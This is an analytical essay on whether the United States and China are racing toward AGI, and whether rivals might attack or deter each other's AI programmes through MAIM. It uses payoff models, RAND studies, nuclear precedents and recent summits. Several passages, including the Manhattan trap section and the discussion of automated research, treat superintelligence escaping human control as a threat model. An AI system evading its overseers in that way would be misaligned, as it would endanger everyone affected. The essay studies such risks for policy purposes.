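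Under these assumptions, the countries are not in a game of chicken, where each would accelerate only if the other held back. One accelerating country is enough to impose the whole cost, c, so holding back avoids no danger once the rival has accelerated. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second accelerating country might add to the risk. If it added a further cost, k, chicken would arise whenever the gain from accelerating was more than c but less than k, for example if the gain were 24, c were 10 and k were 30.

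In the multi-round version, the countries choose in each round whether to hold or accelerate. With probability p, AGI does not arrive in that round, and they collect interim returns such as income from ordinary AI products. These returns are C for each country if both hold, D for each if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone. Once AGI arrives, the game ends with the payoffs above.

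If each country has to pick one strategy and keep to it, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the second bracket is 24 − 10, or 14. If AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, C must exceed F by at least 14. If the chance is one in ten, C only has to exceed F by about 1.6. Restraint is therefore much easier when countries believe AGI is far away, provided that they do better by holding back in the meantime. That condition seems doubtful, because faster development also gives a country better AI to sell.

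Countries can do better by threatening punishment. Under a strategy called "grim trigger", both hold until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Suppose C is 6, D is 5 and F is 7, so that cheating pays a little at first. If AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving in each round, keeping the bargain is worth 114 and breaking it about 99. If the chance is one in two, keeping it is worth 66 and breaking it 68, so the bargain fails. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

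The pace of AI therefore matters even if nothing else changes, because a country has little to fear from punishment when the game may end next year. Abraham and colleagues keep p, the yearly chance of AGI, fixed, but forecasts of fast progress usually imply that it rises over time. A bargain that works today might then fail later, and countries that foresaw this would have less reason to enter it. The threat of punishment also works only if each country can detect cheating.

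Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, reaches a gloomier conclusion. In his model, the United States and China would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. He then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. The prospects improve only when he includes dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and AI with unintended goals, which could give both countries a reason to cooperate on nonproliferation.

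Repeated play can help restraint in one RAND model and hurts it in the other. Repetition generally gives players a chance to punish cheating, but it can also give a cheat time to build up an advantage. Abraham and colleagues rule out the second effect, because in their model a country that accelerated in the last round is no closer to AGI in this one. If a lead grew from round to round, punishment might come too late to matter.

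In both models, shared danger is what makes restraint attractive. The danger has to be large, and both governments have to believe in it.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the case for racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. They accept its two main premises for the sake of argument: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and states are well-informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. They think three dangers follow.

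- **War.** A rival that understood the project would see a threat to its existence and might attack to stop it. The racing state could avoid this if the rival did not understand superintelligence, but that contradicts the premise. It could also work in secret, but the data centres would be too large to hide. Or the rival might think it could win the race itself, in which case victory is far from assured.
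- **Loss of control.** A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten its owner. The sudden leap in ability that would produce a decisive advantage is also the kind that people would find hardest to control, and a race leaves less time to prepare for it.
- **Concentration of power.** The few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well, which would make a coup much easier. An American project meant to defend liberal democracy could end it.

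Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence presents states with an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. They infer that even quite unreliable verification could be enough for states to cooperate.

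That inference depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for a state that holds back alone. Katzke and Futerman themselves treat being at an adversary's mercy as a worst-case outcome for a state. If that payoff were −50 instead, a state would need to be about 86% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. The trap therefore shows that racing is dangerous without showing that holding back is safe. The required confidence would fall again if a shared race were nearly as bad as losing one.

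Another of their examples shows how a government could knowingly accept a terrible risk. Suppose Washington thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead. But if an agreement could cut the chance of China building it below 10%, the same government would hold back out of the same self-interest.

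### The reply of those who favour racing

One can accept these dangers and still argue for racing. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would make AI safer, because the United States could use part of it for safety work and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports this, since in its model a leader far enough ahead takes full precautions. But a narrow lead is very dangerous in the same model, and a country can't know at the start of a race whether its lead will be large or narrow.

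Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out three more arguments for it. Safe AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, and delay would postpone those benefits. Safety research may need the most capable models, to study and to use as researchers, in which case slowing AI would slow safety research too. And if AI begins to speed up its own development, a decisive advantage may be close. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps goes further and argues that accelerating AGI development could make great-power relations more stable.

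Rendall and colleagues answer that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes too much. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, then either intimidate Beijing or disarm it with acceptable losses, and also want a safety regime once it was ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that racing may be justified if a rival is certain to race, but they point out that a state's own choice affects what its rival does. This is their best argument, because people who favour racing often treat the rival's decision as already made.

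The remaining dispute is largely about verification. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that they expose a country's other military secrets. This is hardest for technologies that have both civilian and military uses and are found throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman admit that AI in general fits this description, but they expect a superintelligence project to stand out because it would need the largest data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. That looks optimistic, because the leading companies earn their income from the same line of models that they are trying to make superintelligent, so an inspector might struggle to separate the commercial work from the superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman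 also concede that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder.

### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, thinks the phrase "arms race" misdescribes what armed forces are doing with AI. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more rivals. Military spending normally grows by about 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20 to 25%. In 2020 the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development, roughly 0.7% of its budget. Adopting a new technology to keep up with a rival is ordinary modernisation, as when armies adopted the internal combustion engine. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share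 of the budget at about 1% and described the rivalry as an "adoption competition".

Scharre still considers the competition dangerous and calls it a security dilemma. He cites the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, as an example of haste. Under time pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. A country could rush an AI system into service in the same way without an unusual rise in spending.

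Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, disagree with Scharre's conclusion. They say arms-race dynamics are already observable, and that smaller wars contribute to them by giving states a place to test AI weapons. This is compatible with a low AI share of the budget, because software and drones can change a battlefield at low cost.

Wallace's test works well for weapons, but it can't settle whether there is a race to AGI, because private companies do most of the spending. Abraham and colleagues cite a projection of about $200 billion a year in private AI investment worldwide, some forty times the Pentagon's 2020 figure. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* stresses that these companies want profit and that the leading ones are not building weapons. Beijing would face the same American models whether the companies hurried for profit or out of patriotism. But the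 profit motive means that the United States does not have to decide to race. Its companies will go on competing unless Washington acts to slow them down, which makes holding back the harder choice.

### Are the two governments racing?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition is a better test. Under it, a government racing to AGI avoids anything that would slow its own development and tries to slow its rival's.

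American officials often talk this way. In January, according to the Kroc Institute, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, presented a plan for faster progress towards "military AI dominance" and an "AI-first" force. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and report that his administration has cited the danger of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate AI. But they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on chips and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Chips are the main thing China lacks, so a government set on winning would be unlikely to sell them. In November the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before a summit with China, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

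There is less evidence that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues found in October 2026 that China was not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also did not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people linked to the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to build superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain if Washington fears China. Rendall and colleagues warn that China could still start racing if Beijing comes to believe that it is in a race.

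Public behaviour is an imperfect guide to whether a country is racing, because a country that is behind has good reason to call for restraint whatever its laboratories are doing. On October 16, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps. It also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. The proposal is a step towards the technology controls that Rendall and colleagues had not yet seen. But a country trying to slow its rivals would probably not leave so much available, so the proposal is only weak evidence of a race.

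The United States seems to use the language of a race without a consistent policy behind it, while China seems to be a fast follower that is keeping its options open. This fits the uneven game in which one side values a lead much more than the other. If so, American policy has more influence over whether a race begins than the phrase "AI race" implies, though Beijing could change course before outsiders noticed.

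### What the two countries have agreed

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The commitment does not cover other weapons or the development of AI, and it includes no means of checking compliance.

The next texts followed Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments. They agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange by the end of November, and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI", although the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up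 AI safety channel* (2026). Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the American text is not about superintelligence in the usual sense.

Much of what the leaders agreed at the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, was only spoken. BigGo Finance reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The day after the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reported that China's account did say the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", but that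 is a general principle rather than a military rule.

Bessent's wording is ambiguous. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first might forbid the automatic defences that already protect ships from missiles, while the second would allow them. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. At the same summit, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

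None of these agreements limits how fast either country may develop AI, so both could race at full speed without breaking them. Bessent described the military understanding as separate from the competition. The incident channel might reduce d a little by helping the two governments contain an accident. If they are in an assurance game, regular talks could also make each more confident that the other will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would need an agreement that let them check compliance and punish violations, which they have not begun to draft.

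## Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI or to protect its own lead?

China might attack to stop the United States from building superintelligence even if the two countries had an agreement with perfect inspections. Washington could promise never to use superintelligence against China, and mean it, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it had the technology. China knows this in advance, so it may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it is the main theoretical reason to fear a preventive attack over AI.

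### Why a rising state's promises fail

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there should always be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. Part of his answer is that governments have secrets and reasons to bluff. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct Russia's mistake, because the Russians would not have believed boasts about the Japanese army, and revealing the war plan would have made winning harder. A government with a new AI-designed cyberweapon would face the same problem, because a demonstration could show its rival which flaw to repair.

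A commitment problem can cause war even between governments that know everything about each other. In a model of this problem, everything a declining state and a rising state are competing for, now and in the future, has a total value of 1. The declining state puts a weight of k on the future and 1 − k on the present. Its chance of winning a war is p now and q later. The declining state's losses from fighting now would be c, and the rising state's losses from fighting later would be r, both as shares of what is at stake when the war starts.

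By fighting now, the declining state can expect p − c. If it waits, the most the rising state can concede in the present is everything, which is worth 1 − k. But the rising state could later get 1 − q − r by fighting, so nobody will believe a promise to settle for less. That leaves at most q + r for the declining state. It therefore attacks if

p − c > (1 − k) + k(q + r).

In these examples, k is 0.9 and r is 0.1. (All the numbers are illustrative.)

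| Case | p | q | c | Value of fighting now | Best credible offer | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep decline | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.28 | Yes |
| Slight decline | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | No |
| Steep decline, with a risk of nuclear war | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.28 | No |

At the lower cost of war, the declining state attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall below about 34%.

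This is a rearranged form of a more general condition in Powell (2006), *War as a Commitment Problem*. Powell showed that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power in a single period is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. In his example of preventive war, fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, and both states care a great deal about the future. The declining state attacks if its chance of winning will fall by more than d/(1 − d). If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the fall must be more than 25 percentage points.

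Whether the decline happens "in a single period" depends on the pace of AI. If the decline from 0.6 to 0.1 happens in five equal steps instead of one, the rising state can make large concessions at every step while it is still fairly weak. Working backwards from the last step shows that the best offer it can credibly make at the start is worth about 0.53 to the declining state. War is worth 0.50, so the declining state accepts, even though it will end up just as weak as in the first row of the table. Ann expects the single drop and Ben expects the small steps, so the same theory gives them opposite forecasts.

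Powell traces preemptive attacks to the same mechanism, because a state that decides to keep talking shifts power to its rival by giving it the chance to strike first. Suppose each side would win 70% of the time if it attacked first and 30% if it was attacked, and their combined losses from fighting would equal 0.2 of the value of the stakes. The 0.4 advantage from striking first is larger than those losses, so neither side can trust the other to wait. Fearon notes that repeated dealings don't help here, since a state that loses may not survive to punish the attacker.

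Concessions can also lead to war if they change the balance of power. In Fearon's model, states that bargain over territory never fight as long as each small concession shifts power only slightly. War becomes possible when one more concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts power sharply. Chip sales might fit either case. Selling a rival a few more chips each year would usually shift power gradually, but if some quantity of chips were enough to automate AI research, the shipment that reached that quantity would matter far more than the others.

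### Preventing a monopoly or preserving one

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine how competition over AGI could lead to preventive war. They assume that rapid progress continues rather than trying to predict the technology. They identify the variables that affect the risk of war and use three scenarios to explore how pressure to attack might lead to one. They conclude that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms, but think such a war would more likely be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

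RAND later published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The conclusions are the same, but it now compares "preventive attacks" instead of preventive wars. The change matters because a state could bomb one data centre without wanting or causing a war, so the judgement that war is unlikely does not establish how likely such a raid is.

RAND's version has four key variables, as Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes the study in his newsletter (Clark 2025, *Import AI 430*). The inequality above covers only some of them.

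- **The expected shift in power.** This is the fall from p to q, and how suddenly it comes.
- **How well an attack would work.** The inequality assumes that war settles the matter for good. A raid might only delay the rival.
- **What an attack would cost.** This is c, and nuclear retaliation would be the largest part of it.
- **Whether conflict seems inevitable anyway.** The inequality assumes that the rising state will use every advantage it gains. RAND's variable includes the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands without fighting.

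To see what the second variable adds, suppose that an attacker gains 0.3 from stopping a rival's programme and loses 0.1 from launching a raid, whether or not it works. The raid is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above one in three. If the rival spreads the programme over several sites and the chance drops to one in five, the attacker does better not to attack. RAND recommends protecting data centres in this way, by making them dispersed, hardened and redundant. However, dispersed sites are also harder for arms-control inspectors to check.

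According to RAND, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for the first country to develop it. Slow diffusion lowers the risk. Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers: explaining how powerful AI may become could make leaders more willing to attack, but keeping them ignorant isn't a good policy either. Rendall and colleagues think that leaders without concrete evidence of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely.

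That may be one reason why a country that already has AGI is more likely to attack than one that is behind. The leader has seen what AGI can do, while the follower would be risking war over a forecast. Another reason is probably that war would harm the leader less. Suppose a follower expects its chance of winning to drop from 0.4 to 0.1, and a leader expects its own to drop from 0.8 to 0.5 once its rival catches up. Both drops are 0.3. If the harm from war is 0.3 for the follower and 0.1 for the leader, with the other values as before, only the leader attacks. If the harm is 0.1 for each, both attack, so the difference in harm explains the whole result in this example.

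However, a leader could fight a war with few losses only if AI protected it from retaliation. The leader in this example holds back if its losses from war rise from 0.1 to 0.2, and nuclear retaliation could cause much greater losses than that. The finding about monopolies is therefore most worrying for rivals with few or no nuclear weapons. The United States, for example, might be much more willing to bomb a third country's AI programme than China's.

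### If automated research decides everything

Some forecasters start from Ann's premises and reach a far bleaker conclusion. They assume that AI will automate most of AI research and that no international agreement prevents this. The country with the best AI then also improves its AI the fastest, so its lead keeps growing until it can dominate everyone else. In their forecast, both superpowers devote the full resources of the state to their AI programmes. The race ends with one of them dominant, with AI beyond human control, or with a war that the side that is falling behind starts. Smaller countries can do little except side with a superpower, then hope that it wins, keeps control of its AI and respects their independence.

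In this argument, war becomes likely if the follower can observe or predict the leader's research well enough to see that waiting means total defeat. Secrecy might prevent the war, but it would not help prevent domination or loss of control.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations to advanced AI and similarly concludes that both, especially the commitment problem, contribute to a significant risk of war.

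Burdette and Demelash accept much of this theory. The bleak argument differs from theirs mainly in treating AI capability as the only thing that decides the outcome, so that how well an attack would work, how much harm the attacker would suffer and what the rival intends matter much less. That is reasonable if being second means certain ruin, but even then the expected losses can prevent a war. With q at zero in the first row of the table, the declining state would still hold back if its losses from war exceeded 0.41. To attack, the follower would have to believe that losing the race was about as bad as a nuclear war, or that it could attack without starting one. Similarly, RAND says leaders might gamble if they expected AGI to leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction and also thought they could avoid a general war.

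The two forecasts also differ on who has a reason to attack, which depends on whether a lead lasts. If a lead grows by itself, the leader can wait, while the follower becomes desperate. If rivals can copy the leader's work, the follower is under less pressure, but the leader has a reason to strike before it loses its monopoly. An attack to preserve a monopoly therefore makes most sense when leads are fragile. This is in some tension with the belief in a lasting first-mover advantage that RAND considers so dangerous, since that belief should frighten followers at least as much as leaders. A leader could believe both that its lead is fragile and that a first-mover advantage can last if it thought the advantage would last only as long as it kept others from reaching AGI.

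The evidence so far better fits the case of the fragile lead. Chinese public models are about five to nine months behind American ones, and Lifland and colleagues expect China to be able to steal the method for building a superhuman AI researcher. Neither rules out a sudden American breakaway. But at present China could probably copy an American advance within a year, so it has little reason to start a war with a nuclear power to prevent one. The United States doesn't yet have a monopoly that an attack could protect.

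### The fear of being trampled

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is about what a rival intends to do with its lead. They call it "trampling" when a country uses a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. They doubt that AI will make such an advantage possible, but an adversary that thought it possible might risk nuclear war to avoid being trampled. The adversary might also blame the American government for what private companies build. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from Google's DeepMind, as evidence of American state power.

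Their model gives a threshold for attack. Suppose that the United States is certain to gain a decisive advantage and that its present leaders have no wish to trample anyone. There is still a chance, t, that they will change their minds or that more aggressive people will replace them. If trampling would cost China V and a preventive war would cost it c, waiting has an expected cost of tV. China should therefore attack if t is greater than c/V. If V is 100 and c is 20, a 21% chance of an American change of heart is enough. If nuclear retaliation raises c to 80, China should wait unless the chance is above 80%. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

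Beijing would not be certain that a decisive advantage was possible, that the United States was about to get one, or that Washington would use it to trample China. Suppose it puts the chances at 50%, 50% and 40%, each conditional on the ones before. Multiplying them gives a 10% chance of being trampled, which is below the 20% threshold for attacking. If all three rise to 70%, the result is 34%, and China attacks. Washington could prevent this by sufficiently lowering any one of the three. Patell and Guest concentrate on the last, the chance that Washington would use its advantage this way.

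They call this strategy restraint, and it is hard to make believable. Spending money to show good intentions does not work in their model, because an aggressive government would spend the same amount. It has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid being attacked, since it is waiting for the chance to dominate. A public promise works better if breaking it would harm the government, but the harm has to be larger than the gains from domination. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and a country that dominated the world would have little need for a good reputation.

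Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI should behave. It could also appoint officials with a record of restraint and give Congress more say over first strikes. A more speculative option is to house many American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked an adversary. To try to take the chips back by force, the United States would have to strike the host and the adversary at the same time.

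It is hard to imagine any recent American government agreeing to that, and Patell and Guest say such ideas are far outside normal policy. Some of the milder measures could also backfire, because new rules for AI-designed weapons might suggest that such weapons were coming. More hopefully, they argue that restraint can work without fully convincing Beijing, because it only has to keep the fear below the threshold until China catches up or the balance changes for some other reason.

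### What governments did about rivals' nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent, since several governments have had to decide whether to attack a rival before it got them or built a large arsenal. The cases below are well known but not a complete list.

| Year | State that considered attacking | Target | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | United States | The Soviet Union, before it had a large nuclear force | No attack |
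| 1963–64 | United States | China's programme, before its first test | No attack |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | China's small nuclear force | No attack |
| 1981 | Israel | Iraq's Osiraq reactor | Attack |
| 1994 | United States | North Korea's Yongbyon reactor | No attack; a deal instead |
| 2007 | Israel | A reactor in Syria | Attack |
| 2025 | Israel and the United States | Iran's programme | Attack |

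President Eisenhower took the first case seriously. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which Eisenhower worried about having to keep up an overwhelming deterrent forever. The cost, he wrote, "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". He thought the United States might then have to consider whether it had a duty to start a war at the best available moment.

Eisenhower seems to have believed that deterrence would work but feared how much it would cost, which is a different reason to attack from the commitment problem. Suppose deterrence takes 20% of a country's income every year, and a victorious war would cost 10% of its future income but remove the threat for good. If defeat would cost it everything, the country should fight only if it is at least 89% sure of winning. An endless AI arms race could create the same temptation to attack even if neither side pulled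 ahead.

In all three attacks in the table, nuclear-armed states struck countries without nuclear weapons. (Israel has never confirmed its arsenal, but few people doubt it exists.) This gives some support to Burdette and Demelash, because Israel was protecting a regional monopoly each time. But the United States had a worldwide monopoly until 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it. Whenever the target already had nuclear weapons, the stronger state held back. If that pattern holds for AI, neither the United States nor China is likely to bomb the other's data centres, whatever it might do to a weaker country.

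The comparison is less reassuring in other ways. A first nuclear weapon mostly protects its owner from attack, so a rival that fails to prevent it can usually tolerate it, as the United States has tolerated North Korea's. A decisive lead in AI would threaten the rival itself. Governments also had years to respond to most nuclear programmes, and in several of these cases they used the time to negotiate or to get used to the idea, whereas an intelligence explosion might leave them a few months.

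AI is also harder to destroy than a reactor. A raid can wreck a data centre, but copies of the model stored elsewhere and the researchers' knowledge would survive. Even Israel's destruction of the Osiraq reactor in 1981 did not end Iraq's nuclear programme, because Saddam Hussein's government responded with a larger and more secret one. Large data centres also serve banks, hospitals and ordinary businesses, including foreign ones, so an attacker would make more enemies than Israel did.

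There is also no obvious deadline for attacking an AI programme, and experts don't even agree on how to recognise AGI. Israel, by contrast, bombed Osiraq before the reactor was fuelled, partly because a later raid could have spread radioactive material. A RAND paper that an Argentine military faculty summarised as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* draws on this nuclear history and finds that uncertainty could make the pressure to attack especially strong, or could discourage leaders from taking a great risk while they can't tell how large or how close the danger is. Most of the governments in the table knew roughly what they were trying to prevent, but a government deciding whether to attack an AI laboratory might not know that until much later.

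## Can the threat of sabotage deter a bid for superintelligence?

A government unsure whether to attack a rival's AI laboratory could threaten to attack it instead. If the rival believed the threat and held back, no attack would be necessary. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a strategy on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published that March. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta.

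### What MAIM threatens

Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The clearest example of such a bid is an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems design their successors without human help. Rivals would start with covert interference and openly attack AI facilities only if that failed, so the racing state would have several chances to stop. They would spare data centres that only run consumer services, provided they could identify them.

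Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. In support, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, at sites too large and too hot to hide easily underground. It adds that most laboratories have lax security and that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. It also says that intelligence agencies and cyber forces watch rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it as part of their normal work.

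This shows that states have the means and a possible motive, but not that anyone feels deterred. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* makes the more cautious and more defensible claim that MAIM will become "the default regime" as nations recognize the possibility. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis wondered why, apart from export controls, nobody was yet seeing threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress.

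MAIM is also a policy proposal. Its supporters want rivals to discuss which AI projects they would attack, to build data centres far from cities, and to accept inspections. They also want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that they appear to be preparing a bid for dominance. States would deliberately leave their most valuable technology vulnerable, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

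### What China and the United States would have to do

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy restates the argument in a form that is easier to test. He assumes that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage, then estimates the probability of each of three claims, assuming the earlier ones are true.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
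2. China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these gives about 25%. From the argument, Delaney forecasts that Chinese threats or actions will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. Delaney also concludes that the safest path is for both countries to advance slowly together under the continuing threat of sabotage, and recommends that people try to bring this about.

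China's fear of losing its power depends largely on Ann's premises, especially that automated research would turn a small lead into a decisive one. But superintelligence that escaped American control would threaten China too, so even a trustworthy American promise of restraint would not remove the fear entirely. China may nonetheless be less afraid than this suggests, because its nuclear forces would probably survive and, as Delaney notes, influential people there seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr cites reports that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney's 70% estimate therefore depends on Beijing changing its mind in time.

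Even if Beijing did become afraid, it might not act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States could deter the sabotage itself. Its 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might also prefer to steal from the leading laboratory rather than destroy the source of what it hopes to copy. One defender of MAIM, commenting on the essay, counts theft as a kind of sabotage because it also narrows the gap. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to attack than China does, because it has less hope of catching up.

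Whether Washington would back down is the hardest of the three to judge. Most Americans would presumably rather avoid a nuclear war than win a decisive advantage, and China might offer to slow its own AI in return. But a president might fear looking weak, or might think China was bluffing. Delaney recalls that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. Washington could save face by saying it had slowed down for its own safety reasons.

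The 25% figure counts MAIM as a success only if China causes an actual delay. This leaves out the best outcome for MAIM, in which the United States holds back because it expects sabotage and no attack takes place. The figure also counts an attack that slows American AI by six months as a success, though few people would call that deterrence.

Changing only the probability that China will fear losing its power shows how much depends on the expected path of AI. With Ben's premises, that probability might be 20%, and the product falls to 7%. With Ann's it might be 95%, and the product rises only to 34%, since China must still act and Washington must still give way. (The 20% and 95% are illustrative.)

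### If the decisive advance is invisible

MAIM works best if superintelligence requires a few enormous sites that satellites can see. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips, computing power and data centres could be poor guides to progress, because new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter as much. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 needed much less infrastructure than comparable American models and surprised senior officials in Washington.

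If the decisive advance is an algorithm that runs in existing data centres, a rival would see no new construction or unusual chip purchases. It might miss the advance altogether, in which case there is no deterrence. Or it might come to suspect every large data centre, and then it would be threatening something close to general war rather than limited sabotage.

Even steady progress could have this effect. Suppose that an intelligence recursion needs 90,000 chips and that five American sites have that many. If better algorithms cut the requirement by two-thirds each year, the recursion would need only 10,000 chips after two years, and perhaps 60 sites would have enough. (The numbers of chips and sites are illustrative.) A rival could manage to watch five sites, but it could hardly disable 60 without starting a war.

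This is why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a MAIM regime to be temporary. Sabotaging large projects would not stop researchers elsewhere from improving algorithms and hardware, so deterrence could slow AI but probably not halt it for good. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM can hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a system that is easier to verify. States could also agree to keep their computing power in a few places even after the technology no longer required it, though each would then be tempted to cheat.

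AI companies can already make substantial progress out of public view. Axios reported on November 24, 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. Anyone who judged American progress by released models would have underestimated it. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would make public releases an even less reliable measure of progress.

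The same report is also evidence that secrets leak. If journalists could learn about these models from employees, a competent intelligence service probably knew already. Anthropic and OpenAI have also let the public see signs of their acceleration, through METR's assessment and OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. But outsiders can't easily see what the unreleased models could do for an army, so Beijing may know enough to be alarmed without being able to judge whether the alarm is justified.

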